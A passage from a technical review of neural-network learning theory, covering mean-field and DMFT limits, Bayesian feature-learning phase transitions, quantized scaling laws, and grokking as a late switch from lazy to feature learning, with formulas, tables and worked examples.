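Taking γ to infinity after the width has gone to infinity has the same effect as starting with ever smaller weights. The linear network's curve then approaches the logistic one, and the ratio of the two times in the table slowly approaches 1. At γ = 1,000,000, the ratio is still about 1.3.

Raising the input dimension can also produce a jump, provided the target has no linear part. Take the model of Berthier and colleagues with a purely quadratic target. While the overlap m is small, a neuron whose output weight has the right sign follows approximately

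dm/dt = 2a g₂σ₂ m.

In infinite dimension m starts at exactly zero and never grows, while in finite dimension it starts at about 1/√d and grows exponentially. If the growth rate is 1, multiplying d by 100 adds ln 10, or about 2.3 units of time, to the time m takes to reach 0.1. The growth from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 1.6 units in every dimension. If time is measured in units of ln d, the rise therefore becomes a step as d goes to infinity. For a purely cubic target, the growth rate of m is proportional to m, so the wait before the rise is much longer and scales as √d.

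The theorem that links finite networks to the mean-field limit does not cover these long waits either, because it applies only to training times that do not grow with d. The infinite-dimensional equation correctly predicts that nothing happens over any fixed time, but it does not capture the later escape.

A third way to get jumps is to make the output weights learn much faster than the input weights by sending ε to zero. Berthier and colleagues propose that the network then learns the target one polynomial degree at a time, with a plateau before each degree.

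| Part of the target | Learned at a time proportional to | Duration of the drop, at most proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| constant | ε | ε |
| linear | √ε · ln(1/ε) | √ε |
| quadratic | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/3) |
| cubic | ε^(1/6) | ε^(1/4) |

The input weights are still essential in this limit. The output weights quickly reach the best values for the current overlaps, and further progress then requires the slower input weights to increase those overlaps.

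As ε shrinks, each drop except the one for the constant part becomes short compared with the time before it, but only slowly. For the quadratic part, the ratio of the drop's duration to the wait before it is proportional to ε^(1/12), so lowering ε from 1 to 10⁻⁶ shrinks this ratio only by a factor of about three. In simulations with ReLU neurons and a quadratic target, the stages were well separated at ε = 10⁻⁶. Berthier and colleagues could not see steps of higher degree, because those need an ε so small that the simulations would take too much computation.

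This sequence is proved in several special cases, and approximations and simulations support the rest. But if the activation function lacks a degree-k part, the network never learns the degree-k part of the target. If the target lacks both a constant and a linear part, the sequence fails at the start, because nothing initially moves the neurons towards the hidden direction.

Fixed kernels also learn polynomials one degree at a time, but in dimension d they need on the order of dᵏ training time and dᵏ examples to reach degree k. In the mean-field model, the training time does not depend on d, and the number of examples is proportional to d at every degree. One could therefore tell whether features changed from how the steps of the staircase shift as d grows, but not from the staircase alone.

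### How closely the theory matches finite networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared DMFT's predictions with a tanh network that had three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons and was trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images. The theory reproduced how the kernels evolved and how activations were distributed before and after training. When they varied the width, the match was nearly perfect from about 500 neurons upwards.

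They also tested three simpler theories on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples. One theory kept the kernel fixed, another included only the first correction in γ², and the third left out the correlations between forward and backward passes. All three matched the network as γ approached zero, but failed to track its loss at γ = 1. Only the full DMFT stayed accurate over a wide range of γ. Small corrections to the lazy theory therefore can't be relied on for networks that learn features strongly.

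### A simple mean-field model with a real transition

Some mean-field theories do predict a sharp transition, but as a function of a variable other than training time. In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) consider a two-layer network of finite width trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. They study the weights that this training produces in the long run, not how the weights change along the way. Each neuron interacts with the average of all the others, and that average has to be consistent with how the neurons then behave.

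Their order parameter measures how much of the target the average network output contains. With too little data or too much noise, weight decay and the noise keep the neurons pointing in random directions, and the only stable solution has an order parameter of zero. Past a critical amount of data, that solution becomes unstable and the neurons align with the target. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, the order parameter instead rises smoothly with the amount of data.

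The theory predicted the onset of learning fairly well in networks of 512 ReLU neurons trained on the parity of 4 relevant bits among 35, but test error then fell much faster than predicted. In the real network only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly aligned with the target, while in the theory all of them aligned moderately. The more aligned neurons receive stronger gradients, and as they improve the prediction, they leave less error for the others to correct.

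Göring and colleagues restored this effect by giving each input its own learned weight variance, so that relevant inputs are penalized less. The extended model closely matched the measured errors across dataset sizes and noise levels. They acknowledge that sparse targets like this one may suit the extension particularly well, and that the link to training dynamics remains open. Their result is an example of the Bayesian transitions covered in the next section. It concerns the amount of data, not training time, so it does not contradict the continuity of training curves at fixed γ.

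### A threshold in γ

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, report an apparent threshold in γ. They trained a residual network of width 4,096 on CIFAR-10 split into a sequence of tasks, and measured how much the features for earlier tasks changed while the network learned later ones. The features barely changed below a critical γ, but above it the change rose sharply with γ, and so did forgetting, the relative loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. Overall accuracy was highest at γ ≈ 0.1, where the network could still learn the new tasks without forgetting too much of the old ones.

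This threshold separates training runs with different values of γ and does not imply that features change suddenly within a run. Even the transition between runs may not be sharp. Graldi and colleagues measured feature change as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two feature kernels, which is insensitive to small changes. If a kernel gains a new component of relative size e, the measure rises by only about e²/2. Since e grows as γ² for small γ, the measured change should grow as γ⁴. If we take e = γ² as a rough guide, the measured change is 0.00005 at γ = 0.1, 0.004 at γ = 0.3 and 0.29 at γ = 1. A smooth increase in feature learning would therefore look flat at first and then rise steeply.

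Graldi and colleagues suggest that their learning rate may be another cause. It grows as γ², which suits lazy training but may be too large for rich training. The linear example supports this concern. Its final kernel grows in proportion to γ, so the largest stable learning rate grows as γ rather than γ².

The threshold also depends on how similar successive tasks are. When they were more similar, the features started to move and forgetting started to rise only at a larger γ. A single value of γ is therefore unlikely to separate lazy from rich networks in general. Huang and Deng describe the change between the two regimes as a "symmetry-breaking-like crossover", which fits these results better than a universal transition would.

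The experiments clearly show that richness matters more than width alone. Wider networks forgot less under NTK scaling, because widening them made them lazier, but width made almost no difference under μP with γ = 1. Accuracy was best at γ ≈ 0.1 for every width, so one can tune γ on a small network and reuse the value on a large one.

### Cost, data and architecture

Solving the DMFT equations takes a lot of compute and memory because each kernel has an entry for every pair of examples at every pair of times. With P examples and T time steps, each kernel has P²T² entries, and computing them takes on the order of P³T³ operations. For 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, a single kernel would fill about 20 petabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that solving the theory takes less compute than training the network only if the width is much larger than PT. Graldi and colleagues therefore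 limited their infinite-width simulations to a two-layer network and 30 images of handwritten digits. Those simulations showed the same rise in forgetting with γ.

The mean-field equation for ρ has a similar problem. For 100-dimensional inputs, a grid with ten points per weight would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Berthier and colleagues avoid this problem only because their target depends on a single direction of the input. Without such a symmetry, the practical way to solve the equation is to simulate many neurons, which amounts to training a wide network.

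DMFT holds the number of examples and the training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that other behaviour may appear when the dataset grows in proportion to the width, or when training time grows with the logarithm of the width. Their derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, but it reproduces the infinite-width equations that Yang and Hu had obtained with a different method.

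Researchers have since extended such limits beyond simple layered networks. In his lecture slides *Scaling neural networks*, Pehlevan lists versions for residual networks from 2023 and for transformers from 2025, and notes that one architecture may have several feature-learning limits. A transformer can grow in depth, number of attention heads or head size, so calling it "infinitely wide" does not by itself determine which equations apply.

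## Phase transitions as data grows, and how many of them add up to a smooth curve

A plateau during training depends partly on the path the weights take. To see what the data alone make possible, one can ignore that path and study either the finished network, as Göring and colleagues did, or an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of its examples. One then varies the number of examples, n, and a feature may become learnable only when n exceeds some threshold.

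The ideal learner is Bayesian. It begins with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and lowers the probability of settings that fit the examples badly. It predicts the average output over all settings, weighted by the updated probabilities. If the starting probabilities are right, no other method has a smaller average squared error. If training with weight decay and added noise runs long enough, the final weights are a random draw from the updated probabilities.

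### Two competing solutions

Suppose the label depends only on the input's position z along one hidden direction in d dimensions. It equals (z³ − 3z)/√6 plus noise of variance ν. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate how well the ideal learner finds such a direction when the labels are very noisy and n is much larger than d. Let q be the overlap between the true direction and a random draw from the directions that the learner still considers plausible. At q = 0 it knows nothing about the direction, and at q = 1 it knows the direction exactly. For this cubic function, the learner's overlap is the q that maximizes

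F(q) = R q³ + q + ln(1 − q), with R = n/(dν).

The signal-to-noise ratio R grows with the number of examples. The term Rq³ increases with the overlap q because greater overlap improves the fit. The other two terms add up to a penalty, which reflects how few directions in a high-dimensional space lie close to the true one. F is always zero at q = 0, so a second peak is higher only if F is positive there.

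| R | Overlap at the second peak | Score there | Overlap of the ideal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | no second peak | – | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.61 | −0.014 | 0 |
| 1.456 | 0.645 | 0 | tie |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The second peak appears at R = 4/3 but stays lower than the peak at q = 0 until R reaches 1.456. At that point the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.645, which physicists call a first-order transition. Both solutions exist on either side of the transition, and only which peak is higher changes, just as liquid water and vapour are both possible states near the boiling point.

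In high dimensions, a peak whose score is higher by only 0.01 has practically all the probability, because the probability of an overlap grows exponentially with d times its score, apart from a constant factor in the exponent. The range of R in which both solutions have appreciable probability shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so this transition meets Zhao's criterion of sharpening as the system grows.

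The shape of the function determines whether there is a jump. For small q the penalty is about −q²/2. A reward that starts with a term proportional to q outweighs this penalty near q = 0 at any R, so learning begins with the first examples. A reward that starts with q² is of the same order as the penalty, so the overlap can grow continuously from zero once R is large enough. A reward that starts with q³ is always smaller than the penalty near q = 0, so the overlap can leave zero only by jumping to a separate, distant peak when that peak becomes the highest. Nguyen and Barbier find all three cases for a single hidden direction. ReLU shows no transition, the absolute value shows a continuous one, and tanh shows a jump once they remove its linear part.

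### Neurons that switch a few at a time

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) apply the idea of competing solutions to individual neurons. They train with weight decay and noise until the weight distribution settles. In their first task, the label is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), a linear function with a small cubic correction, where z is the input's position along a hidden direction. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's input weights and this direction.

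Their theory has three phases. With little data or much noise, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. The features adapt slightly and smoothly in this phase, because the fluctuations grow along the hidden direction. Past a critical point, some neurons jump to an overlap near 1 or −1 while the rest stay around zero. With still more data, all the neurons specialize.

The middle phase exists because each neuron that specializes reduces the error that drives the others to specialize, as in Göring and colleagues' network. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where each droplet that forms lowers the pressure and so delays the next. The two solutions therefore remain equally favourable over a range of conditions, and the share of specialized neurons rises gradually across that range.

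For the cubic task, the transition depends on the combination

u = n²s/(ν²dN),

where N is the width, ν is the variance of the training noise, and s/N is the average squared output weight before the network sees any data. The predicted critical value is about 30. Doubling the data and halving the noise variance have the same effect on u, while widening the network at fixed s lowers it. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. With those numbers, u reaches 30 at a noise variance of about 0.18. In the experiment, the networks began to learn the cubic part near that value, and the onset became sharper as the researchers scaled up the whole system. The distribution of overlaps also developed the predicted second peak near 1.

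A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn a cubic function in 150 dimensions, more than a hundred times as many as the network needs. Rubin and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear part of the target, which is easy to learn and reveals the direction that the cubic part also depends on. They have an analytical argument for this but no full proof.

The second task is addition modulo a prime number, a standard test for grokking. They solved the theory's equation numerically instead of training networks, and compared the predicted weights with those from earlier experiments. They added an unusual weight penalty to keep the theory solvable, though more natural penalties gave similar results in an approximate calculation. For a prime of 401, the mixed phase runs from a noise variance of 0.227 down to 0.175. The error is flat before this phase and falls by 30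 percent across it, so the whole network's error curve has only a kink, even though individual neurons jump.

These transitions occur as noise, data or width varies, so they are not direct evidence about changes over training time. The main calculation also replaces the training set with an average over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues show separately that the feature learning persists with finite training sets that do have this gap. Researchers still dispute whether grokking itself is a first-order transition. According to *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), one rival account describes it as the slow relaxation of a glass, with no phase transition. The paper argues that researchers should vary the system size, track a measure of the internal representation and rule out a smooth crossover before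 they test the order of the transition.

### A threshold for each feature

Nguyen and Barbier's main result concerns a network with many hidden directions of unequal importance. The labels come from a teacher network,

y = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) + noise of variance ν,

with k features wᵢ at right angles to each other, and k proportional to the input dimension d. The weights vᵢ rank the features by importance, and their squares add up to 1. The ideal learner knows everything about the teacher except the directions wᵢ. The activation σ must have no quadratic part, which holds for every odd function, such as tanh. Its linear part plays no role in the transitions, because with n much larger than d the learner can estimate the total linear effect of all features and subtract it.

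To a learner looking for feature i, whatever it does not yet know about the other features acts as extra noise. The search for each feature therefore reduces to the single-direction problem, with signal-to-noise ratio

Rᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ² / (ν + E),

where E is the learner's current test error. A feature is recoverable only if Rᵢ exceeds a threshold set by the activation, which is 1.456 for the cubic function. The overlaps determine E, and E determines the overlaps, so Nguyen and Barbier solve for both together. As n grows, the features cross the threshold in order of importance. Each overlap jumps as its feature crosses, and the error drops slightly each time.

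The error has two parts. A recovered feature still contributes about d/n, because the learner has to estimate its d coordinates from n examples. A feature below the threshold contributes about vᵢ², its entire share of the signal. If importance falls as a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−β) with β above ½, the condition on Rᵢ gives the number of recoverable features, and adding up the two parts gives the error:

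recoverable features ∝ (n/d)^(1/(2β)) and E ∝ n^(1/(2β) − 1).

For β = 1, the number of recoverable features grows as √n and the error shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable features and halves the error. The full equations give these values for the cubic activation, a noise variance of 1 and a very large total number of features.

| Examples per input dimension | Recoverable features | Error, as a share of the signal |
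|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 16,000 | 81 | 1.3% |
| 64,000 | 162 | 0.6% |

About two fifths of the error in each row comes from features that the learner has recovered but not yet estimated exactly. Once all k features are recoverable, more data only refines them, and the error falls as kd/n, so four times the data cuts the error to a quarter.

The individual jumps soon become invisible in the total error. In this example, the twentieth feature lowers the error by about 0.8 percent when it crosses the threshold, and the hundredth by about 0.16 percent. The jumps also get closer together relative to the amount of data. Going from one recoverable feature to two takes roughly four times the data, but going from 20 to 21 takes only 10 percent more.

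### What training can reach

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation assumes that the overlaps settle on definite values and that the unknown features together act like independent Gaussian noise, so it is not a proof. Simulations matched the predicted overlaps and errors with as few as 200 input dimensions, but they started with the recoverable features set to the teacher's weights. From a random start, the sampling method could take exponentially long to find those features. The simulations therefore confirm the predicted overlaps and error for a learner already near the predicted solution, but they don't test the predicted number of recoverable features or whether the ideal learner would settle on this solution at all.

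The theory also assumes structureless Gaussian inputs and features that don't interact. The jumps require an activation without a quadratic part, although Nguyen and Barbier expect the power laws to hold more generally.

Real training may also need more data than the ideal learner does. In the cubic example, q = 0 remains a local peak of F however much data there is, so a method that improves its solution step by step may stay there even when a better solution exists, much as very pure water can remain liquid above its boiling point. Nguyen and Barbier expect a gap between what the data determine and what known efficient methods can find, because the cubic problem is equivalent to one for which researchers have already established such a gap.

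They tested ordinary training with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its step sizes, on a tanh teacher with 100 features in 200 dimensions and β = 1. With 40,000 examples, a student network with fewer neurons than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student used its extra neurons to fit features that could not be recovered from the data. Below the best width, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Students with about as many neurons as there were recoverable features followed the ideal learner's power laws in both regimes, except with very large training sets. There, Adam still missed about 5 percent of the features, all among the weakest, and the error fell more slowly than predicted. The cause could be a higher threshold for Adam or the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of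 passes through the data, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the sum is smooth

Suppose the kth skill contributes k^(−a) to the loss, with a above 1, and a model has acquired the first K skills. As with the modes of a fixed kernel, the remaining loss is about K^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), or 1/K for a = 2. In that case, the first skill removes 61 percent of the loss, the tenth removes 10 percent of the loss remaining at that point, and the hundredth removes 1 percent. On a log-log plot, the stepped curve soon looks like a straight line.

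Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) based a theory of large models on this argument in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge, or quanta, in order of how often they are useful. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, so does the loss, even though the network learns each chunk suddenly. They confirmed this prediction on toy datasets, then used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with the exponent the theory requires, though they call this finding tentative.

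Later work supports parts of this picture and questions others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of how data points cluster, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, a network trained with an adaptive optimizer learns the nth skill at a time proportional to n. The two exponents are then equal for steep frequency distributions, which seems closer to published scaling laws.

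Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills arrive in discrete units. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved something similar for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples. The target is again a weighted sum of functions of hidden directions at right angles to each other, with weights p^(−β) for the pth direction. The functions are even and have no quadratic part, so each direction is hard to find. In the simplest case, of degree four, the squared overlap m between a neuron and a direction of weight a grows as

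dm/dt ≈ 8am², which gives m(t) = 1/(1/m₀ − 8at),

as long as m is small. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical starting value is 0.001. With a = 1, the formula then blows up at time 125. Halfway there m is still only 0.002, at 90 percent of the time it is 0.01, and at 99 percent it is 0.1. The neuron spends nearly all of its training close to where it started.

Many such searches go on at once, and they could easily interfere with each other. Ren and colleagues show that they barely do. While the weights are small, the neurons hardly affect one another, and once a neuron has found its direction, that direction drops out of the error and stops attracting the others. Each direction therefore has its own transition time, and the transition becomes sharper relative to that time as the dimension grows. The pth direction arrives at a time proportional to p^β and removes p^(−2β) of the loss, so

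L(t) ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β),

until the student runs out of neurons. The theorem requires very small initial weights, small learning rates and an input dimension far larger than the number of hidden directions. Ren and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the exact expected loss, with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions. The first few steps were visible in the loss curve, which then settled into a power law and finally levelled off. As a function of compute, it fell slightly faster than the theory predicts.

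A fixed kernel can produce nearly the same curve. If β = 1 and the unit of time is chosen so that direction p arrives at time p, the loss is about 1/t. If a kernel has eigenvalues 1/k and mode k starts with a squared error of 1/k², each mode's error decays exponentially, without jumps, and the loss is about 1/(2t).

| Time | Loss, sudden features | Loss, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
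| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

The two curves differ by a factor of two, which a different learning rate would remove. If each term in the sum fades over a twentyfold increase in time instead of disappearing at once, only the constant in front of the power law changes.

The exponents for data can coincide too. If one chooses the learning rate to suit a known number of examples n, the loss in Ren and colleagues' model scales as n^(1/(2β) − 1). Nguyen and Barbier found the same exponent for the ideal learner, and Ren and colleagues note that it also agrees with analyses of linear models, which have no feature learning. But the amounts of data needed differ greatly. For functions of degree four, the number of examples stochastic gradient descent needs grows as d³, while the ideal learner's threshold, for a somewhat different class of functions, grows as d.

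### When one jump dominates

The sum is smooth only if the features differ enough in importance and don't depend on each other. If all k features in Nguyen and Barbier's teacher have the same weight, they have the same signal-to-noise ratio and cross the threshold together, so the error falls in a single large jump. A slowly decaying hierarchy, with β below ½, gives a curve between these two extremes. Many weak features of almost equal importance become recoverable within a narrow range of n, so the error falls unusually steeply just before the last of them crosses.

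Depth can also cause features to become recoverable together. Nguyen and Barbier extend their calculation to a teacher with two hidden layers of k₁ and k₂ neurons. The second layer's features are functions of the first layer's outputs, and neither layer is recoverable without the other. The ideal learner recovers nothing until the number of examples reaches a threshold proportional to k₁d, however unequal the features are. At that threshold, the entire first layer and the most important second-layer features become recoverable in one jump. In an example with 100 neurons in each layer and 100 input dimensions, this jump removes most of the error. Recovering each later second-layer feature removes only about a hundredth of the remaining error, too little to see on the plot. After the first jump, the error falls as k₁d/n for every ranking of the features.

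This calculation is as heuristic as the one for a single layer, and the simulations that check it also started from the teacher's weights. Still, it suggests that we should expect an abrupt change in the total loss when many skills depend on one shared component the learner does not yet have. Nam and colleagues' skill model and the additive models of Michaud and Ren leave out such dependence.

### Smooth curves with a different exponent

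Feature learning can also speed up a smooth power law. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the features of a network's initial tangent kernel and let training change how strongly the network uses each one. The richness γ sets how fast these strengths change.

With a fixed kernel, the loss falls as t^(−s), where s is the earlier exponent (a − 1)/b for power-law spectra. A small s means the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task. Bordelon and colleagues call a task hard if s is below 1. Representing such a target exactly with the initial features would require infinitely large weights. They argue that real datasets are usually hard in this sense.

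Let χ be the exponent of the loss when features change. In their theory, the network at time t has reached the loss that a fixed kernel would reach at time

t + γt^(2−χ).

If χ is below 1, the second term eventually dominates, so the loss falls as t^(−s(2−χ)). That exponent has to equal χ itself, and solving χ = s(2 − χ) gives

χ = 2s/(1 + s).

This is consistent only if s is below 1. For easier tasks the first term matters at least as much, and the exponent stays at s.

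| s | Exponent, fixed features | Exponent, changing features | Extra training to halve the loss, fixed | Extra training to halve the loss, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1,024 times | 45 times |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 16 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent on the hardest tasks. On easy ones, it lowers the loss only by a constant factor. In both cases, the loss curves are smooth power laws at late times for every simulated γ. Experiments with fully connected networks on functions of a circle, and with convolutional networks on images, supported the distinction between hard and easy tasks.

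In this theory, feature learning changes how the loss depends on training time but not how it depends on model size, so it changes the best way to divide a compute budget between the two. For a kernel with b = 2 and s = 0.25, the number of training steps should grow as the square of the model size N when features are fixed, but only as N^1.25 when they change. More of any extra compute should therefore go to model size when the network learns features.

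In this model, training can strengthen or weaken existing features but cannot search for a hidden direction from scratch. The model complements those of Ren and of Nguyen and Barbier by showing that features can change throughout training without producing even small hidden jumps.

A smooth total loss is therefore compatible with fixed features, gradually growing features or thousands of separate transitions. Its exponent alone doesn't identify the cause either, because a loss that falls as t^(−0.4) could come from a lazy network on a task with s = 0.4 or from a feature-learning network on a task with s = 0.25. Telling these two apart requires measuring s from the network's initial kernel and comparing the lazy prediction with the actual curve. Bordelon and colleagues cite earlier experiments on real data in which networks that learned features improved faster than fixed-feature theory predicted.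 This mismatch, not any visible jump, led them to build the model.

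## Grokking as a late switch from lazy to feature learning

A network can also switch from lazy training to feature learning within a single run. Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking is such a switch, in which the early lazy fit generalizes badly and feature learning comes late. The best-known examples come from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network trained on 40 percent of all sums a + b modulo 97 might soon get all its training sums right while doing no better than chance on the other sums. Much later, its accuracy on the other sums climbs to 100 percent.

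### A kernel that prefers linear functions

Kumar and colleagues study the idea in the same small network that illustrated kernel-task alignment earlier. It has N hidden neurons, and all its output weights stay fixed at 1:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The target is y = ½(β·x)², a quadratic function of the input's position along one hidden direction β. The inputs are D-dimensional Gaussian vectors with variance 1/D in each dimension. The laziness scale α multiplies the network's output, and ε sets the strength of the neurons' quadratic response.

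Two averages over the neurons determine the whole function. If w̄ is the average of the weight vectors wᵢ, and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, then

f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

In a wide network, w̄ starts near zero and M near the identity matrix, so the network initially favours no direction. Its tangent kernel is then x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)², which favours linear functions. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate that a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target. (The derivation in their appendix has ε² in place of ε, which agrees with the kernel formula.) A network that turns M towards β can learn the target from a number of examples proportional to D. With a training set between these two sizes, only a network that changes its features can generalize.

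The test error splits into three terms:

test error = (average error)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D.

The first term is large when the predictions are too high or too low on average. The second measures how poorly the features align with β, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared matrix entries. The third penalizes any linear component of the output, because the target has none. If |β|² = D, a network that always outputs zero has a test error of 0.75, with 0.25 from the first term and 0.5 from the second.

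In a small training set, the labels correlate with some linear functions by chance. The initial kernel is biased towards linear functions, so the network fits the labels with them. The third term grows, and the test error rises while the training error falls. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the data), M starts to turn towards β and the linear parts of the neurons begin to cancel, so the test error drops.

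Kumar and colleagues conclude that the delay arises under three conditions. The labels must be poorly aligned with the initial kernel, or the lazy fit would already generalize. The network must start lazy, or it would learn the right features straight away. The training set must be of intermediate size. Their network never generalized with 50 examples and grokked with 120, while with 500 its training and test errors fell together.

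### Experiments that lengthen or remove the delay

Increasing α alone made the delay on the quadratic task steadily longer, and a small α removed it. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² so that every network's output started to change at the same speed. The networks therefore differed in how far their weights had to move. Networks with very large α ended with a poor test error because they stayed lazy throughout training.

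Changing the size of the initial weights had the same effect as changing α, as expected if both act by changing how lazy the training is. The value of α also controlled the delay on MNIST handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

Kumar and colleagues varied the alignment without changing α by keeping the inputs and replacing the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, ordered by decreasing eigenvalue. With the first eigenvector as labels, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it generalized after a delay, and with the 100th it did not generalize at all. More training data made some of the harder labels learnable.

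Networks with poor initial alignment (small ε) had a longer delay but a lower final test error, because they could reduce the error only by learning better features.

These experiments are evidence against earlier explanations in which the network generalizes because its weights shrink. Kumar and colleagues found grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, both on the quadratic task and on addition modulo 23. The total size of the weights increased during training on both tasks. In a modular-addition run of this kind, training accuracy reached 100 percent at about 2,000 epochs and the network generalized at 3,000 to 4,000, a fairly short delay.

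### How features can change after the fit

A network that has fitted its data perfectly has no error left to drive further learning. For squared error and gradient flow without weight decay, one can bound how far the weights still travel once the training loss has fallen to L:

remaining distance ≤ √(2L/λ_min).

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table over the rest of training. If L = 0.01, the weights can move by at most 0.14 when λ_min = 1, but by up to 14 when λ_min = 0.0001. The features can therefore change a lot late in training only if the kernel learns some directions very slowly, which is consistent with the condition that the labels be misaligned with the kernel.

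The bound also helps to settle a disagreement about whether regression tasks can produce grokking without weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, to their knowledge, this cannot happen. This is right if the network has reached exactly zero training loss, because the weights then stop changing. But Kumar and colleagues' networks had a low, nonzero training loss when the test loss began to fall. In their modular-addition example, training accuracy was already perfect at a loss of about 0.06, and the loss kept falling long afterwards.

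Weight decay removes the limit on how far the weights can move late in training, because it keeps changing them even when the training error is zero. It can therefore produce much longer delays before the network generalizes.

### Proofs of a late switch

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that large initial weights and a little weight decay can produce a sharp switch. The proof applies to networks whose output scales as a fixed power q of the size of the weights, like the bias-free ReLU networks described earlier. The initial weights are cθ₀, where c is large and θ₀ is chosen so that the initial output is zero. Weight decay of strength ω adds (ω/2)|θ|² to the loss.

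At first, weight decay shrinks the weights but barely turns them, so at time t they are close to ce^(−ωt)θ₀. The output scale is then (ce^(−ωt)) to the power q. While this scale is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a kernel method. The kernel shrinks in overall size but keeps its initial shape. The output scale falls to about 1 at time

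t = (ln c)/ω,

and the lazy phase ends there.

For classification, the theorem shows that slightly before this time, the network is the classifier that separates the training classes by the widest margin using the initial kernel. Slightly after it, the network approaches a solution that satisfies the optimality conditions for the widest margin the full network can achieve with weights of a given size. Such a solution generally requires features different from the initial ones. For regression, the network similarly moves from the kernel solution towards one with the smallest possible weights.

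As c goes to infinity, the switch becomes sharp relative to the waiting time, but probably only slowly. In a two-layer network, the output scale takes roughly 2.3/ω to fall from 10 to 0.1 whatever the value of c, while the wait grows from roughly 4.6/ω at c = 100 to 9.2/ω at c = 10,000. The switch sharpens logarithmically, as it does in the network of two multiplied weights.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network of 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 percent within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after about ten times as many. At a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay alone takes 5 million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of 2.7, a time comparable to the observed delay. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump further. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually,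 but gradually. Too much weight decay eventually ruined the fit to the training set.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover this ReLU network. It also does not guarantee that the later solution generalizes better. Lyu and colleagues trained a network whose late phase favours rules that use few input variables. The network grokked when the true rule used only three variables. When the data suited the initial kernel better, test accuracy was perfect at first and then suddenly dropped, which they call misgrokking. A late switch to feature learning therefore improves generalization only when the new solution suits the task.

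### Fitting first and shrinking the weights afterwards

Boursier and colleagues drop the requirement of large initial weights. They let the weight decay ω go to zero and show that training separates into two stages. In the first, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions that fit the data. In an overparameterized network, these solutions form a continuous surface. In the second stage, which takes a time of about 1/ω, the weights drift along this surface in the direction that shrinks them fastest:

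dθ/ds = −P(θ)θ, with s = ωt.

The projection P keeps only the movements that leave the training loss at its minimum. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a well-behaved surface of solutions. It excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because on such tasks the weights grow without limit without weight decay.

One experiment used a product of two factors, which allowed a rank of up to ten, to fill in the missing half of the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three. With a weight decay of 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by about time 1, but its matrix had too many large modes. From about time 100, all but three of them started to decay, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix while still fitting the known entries.

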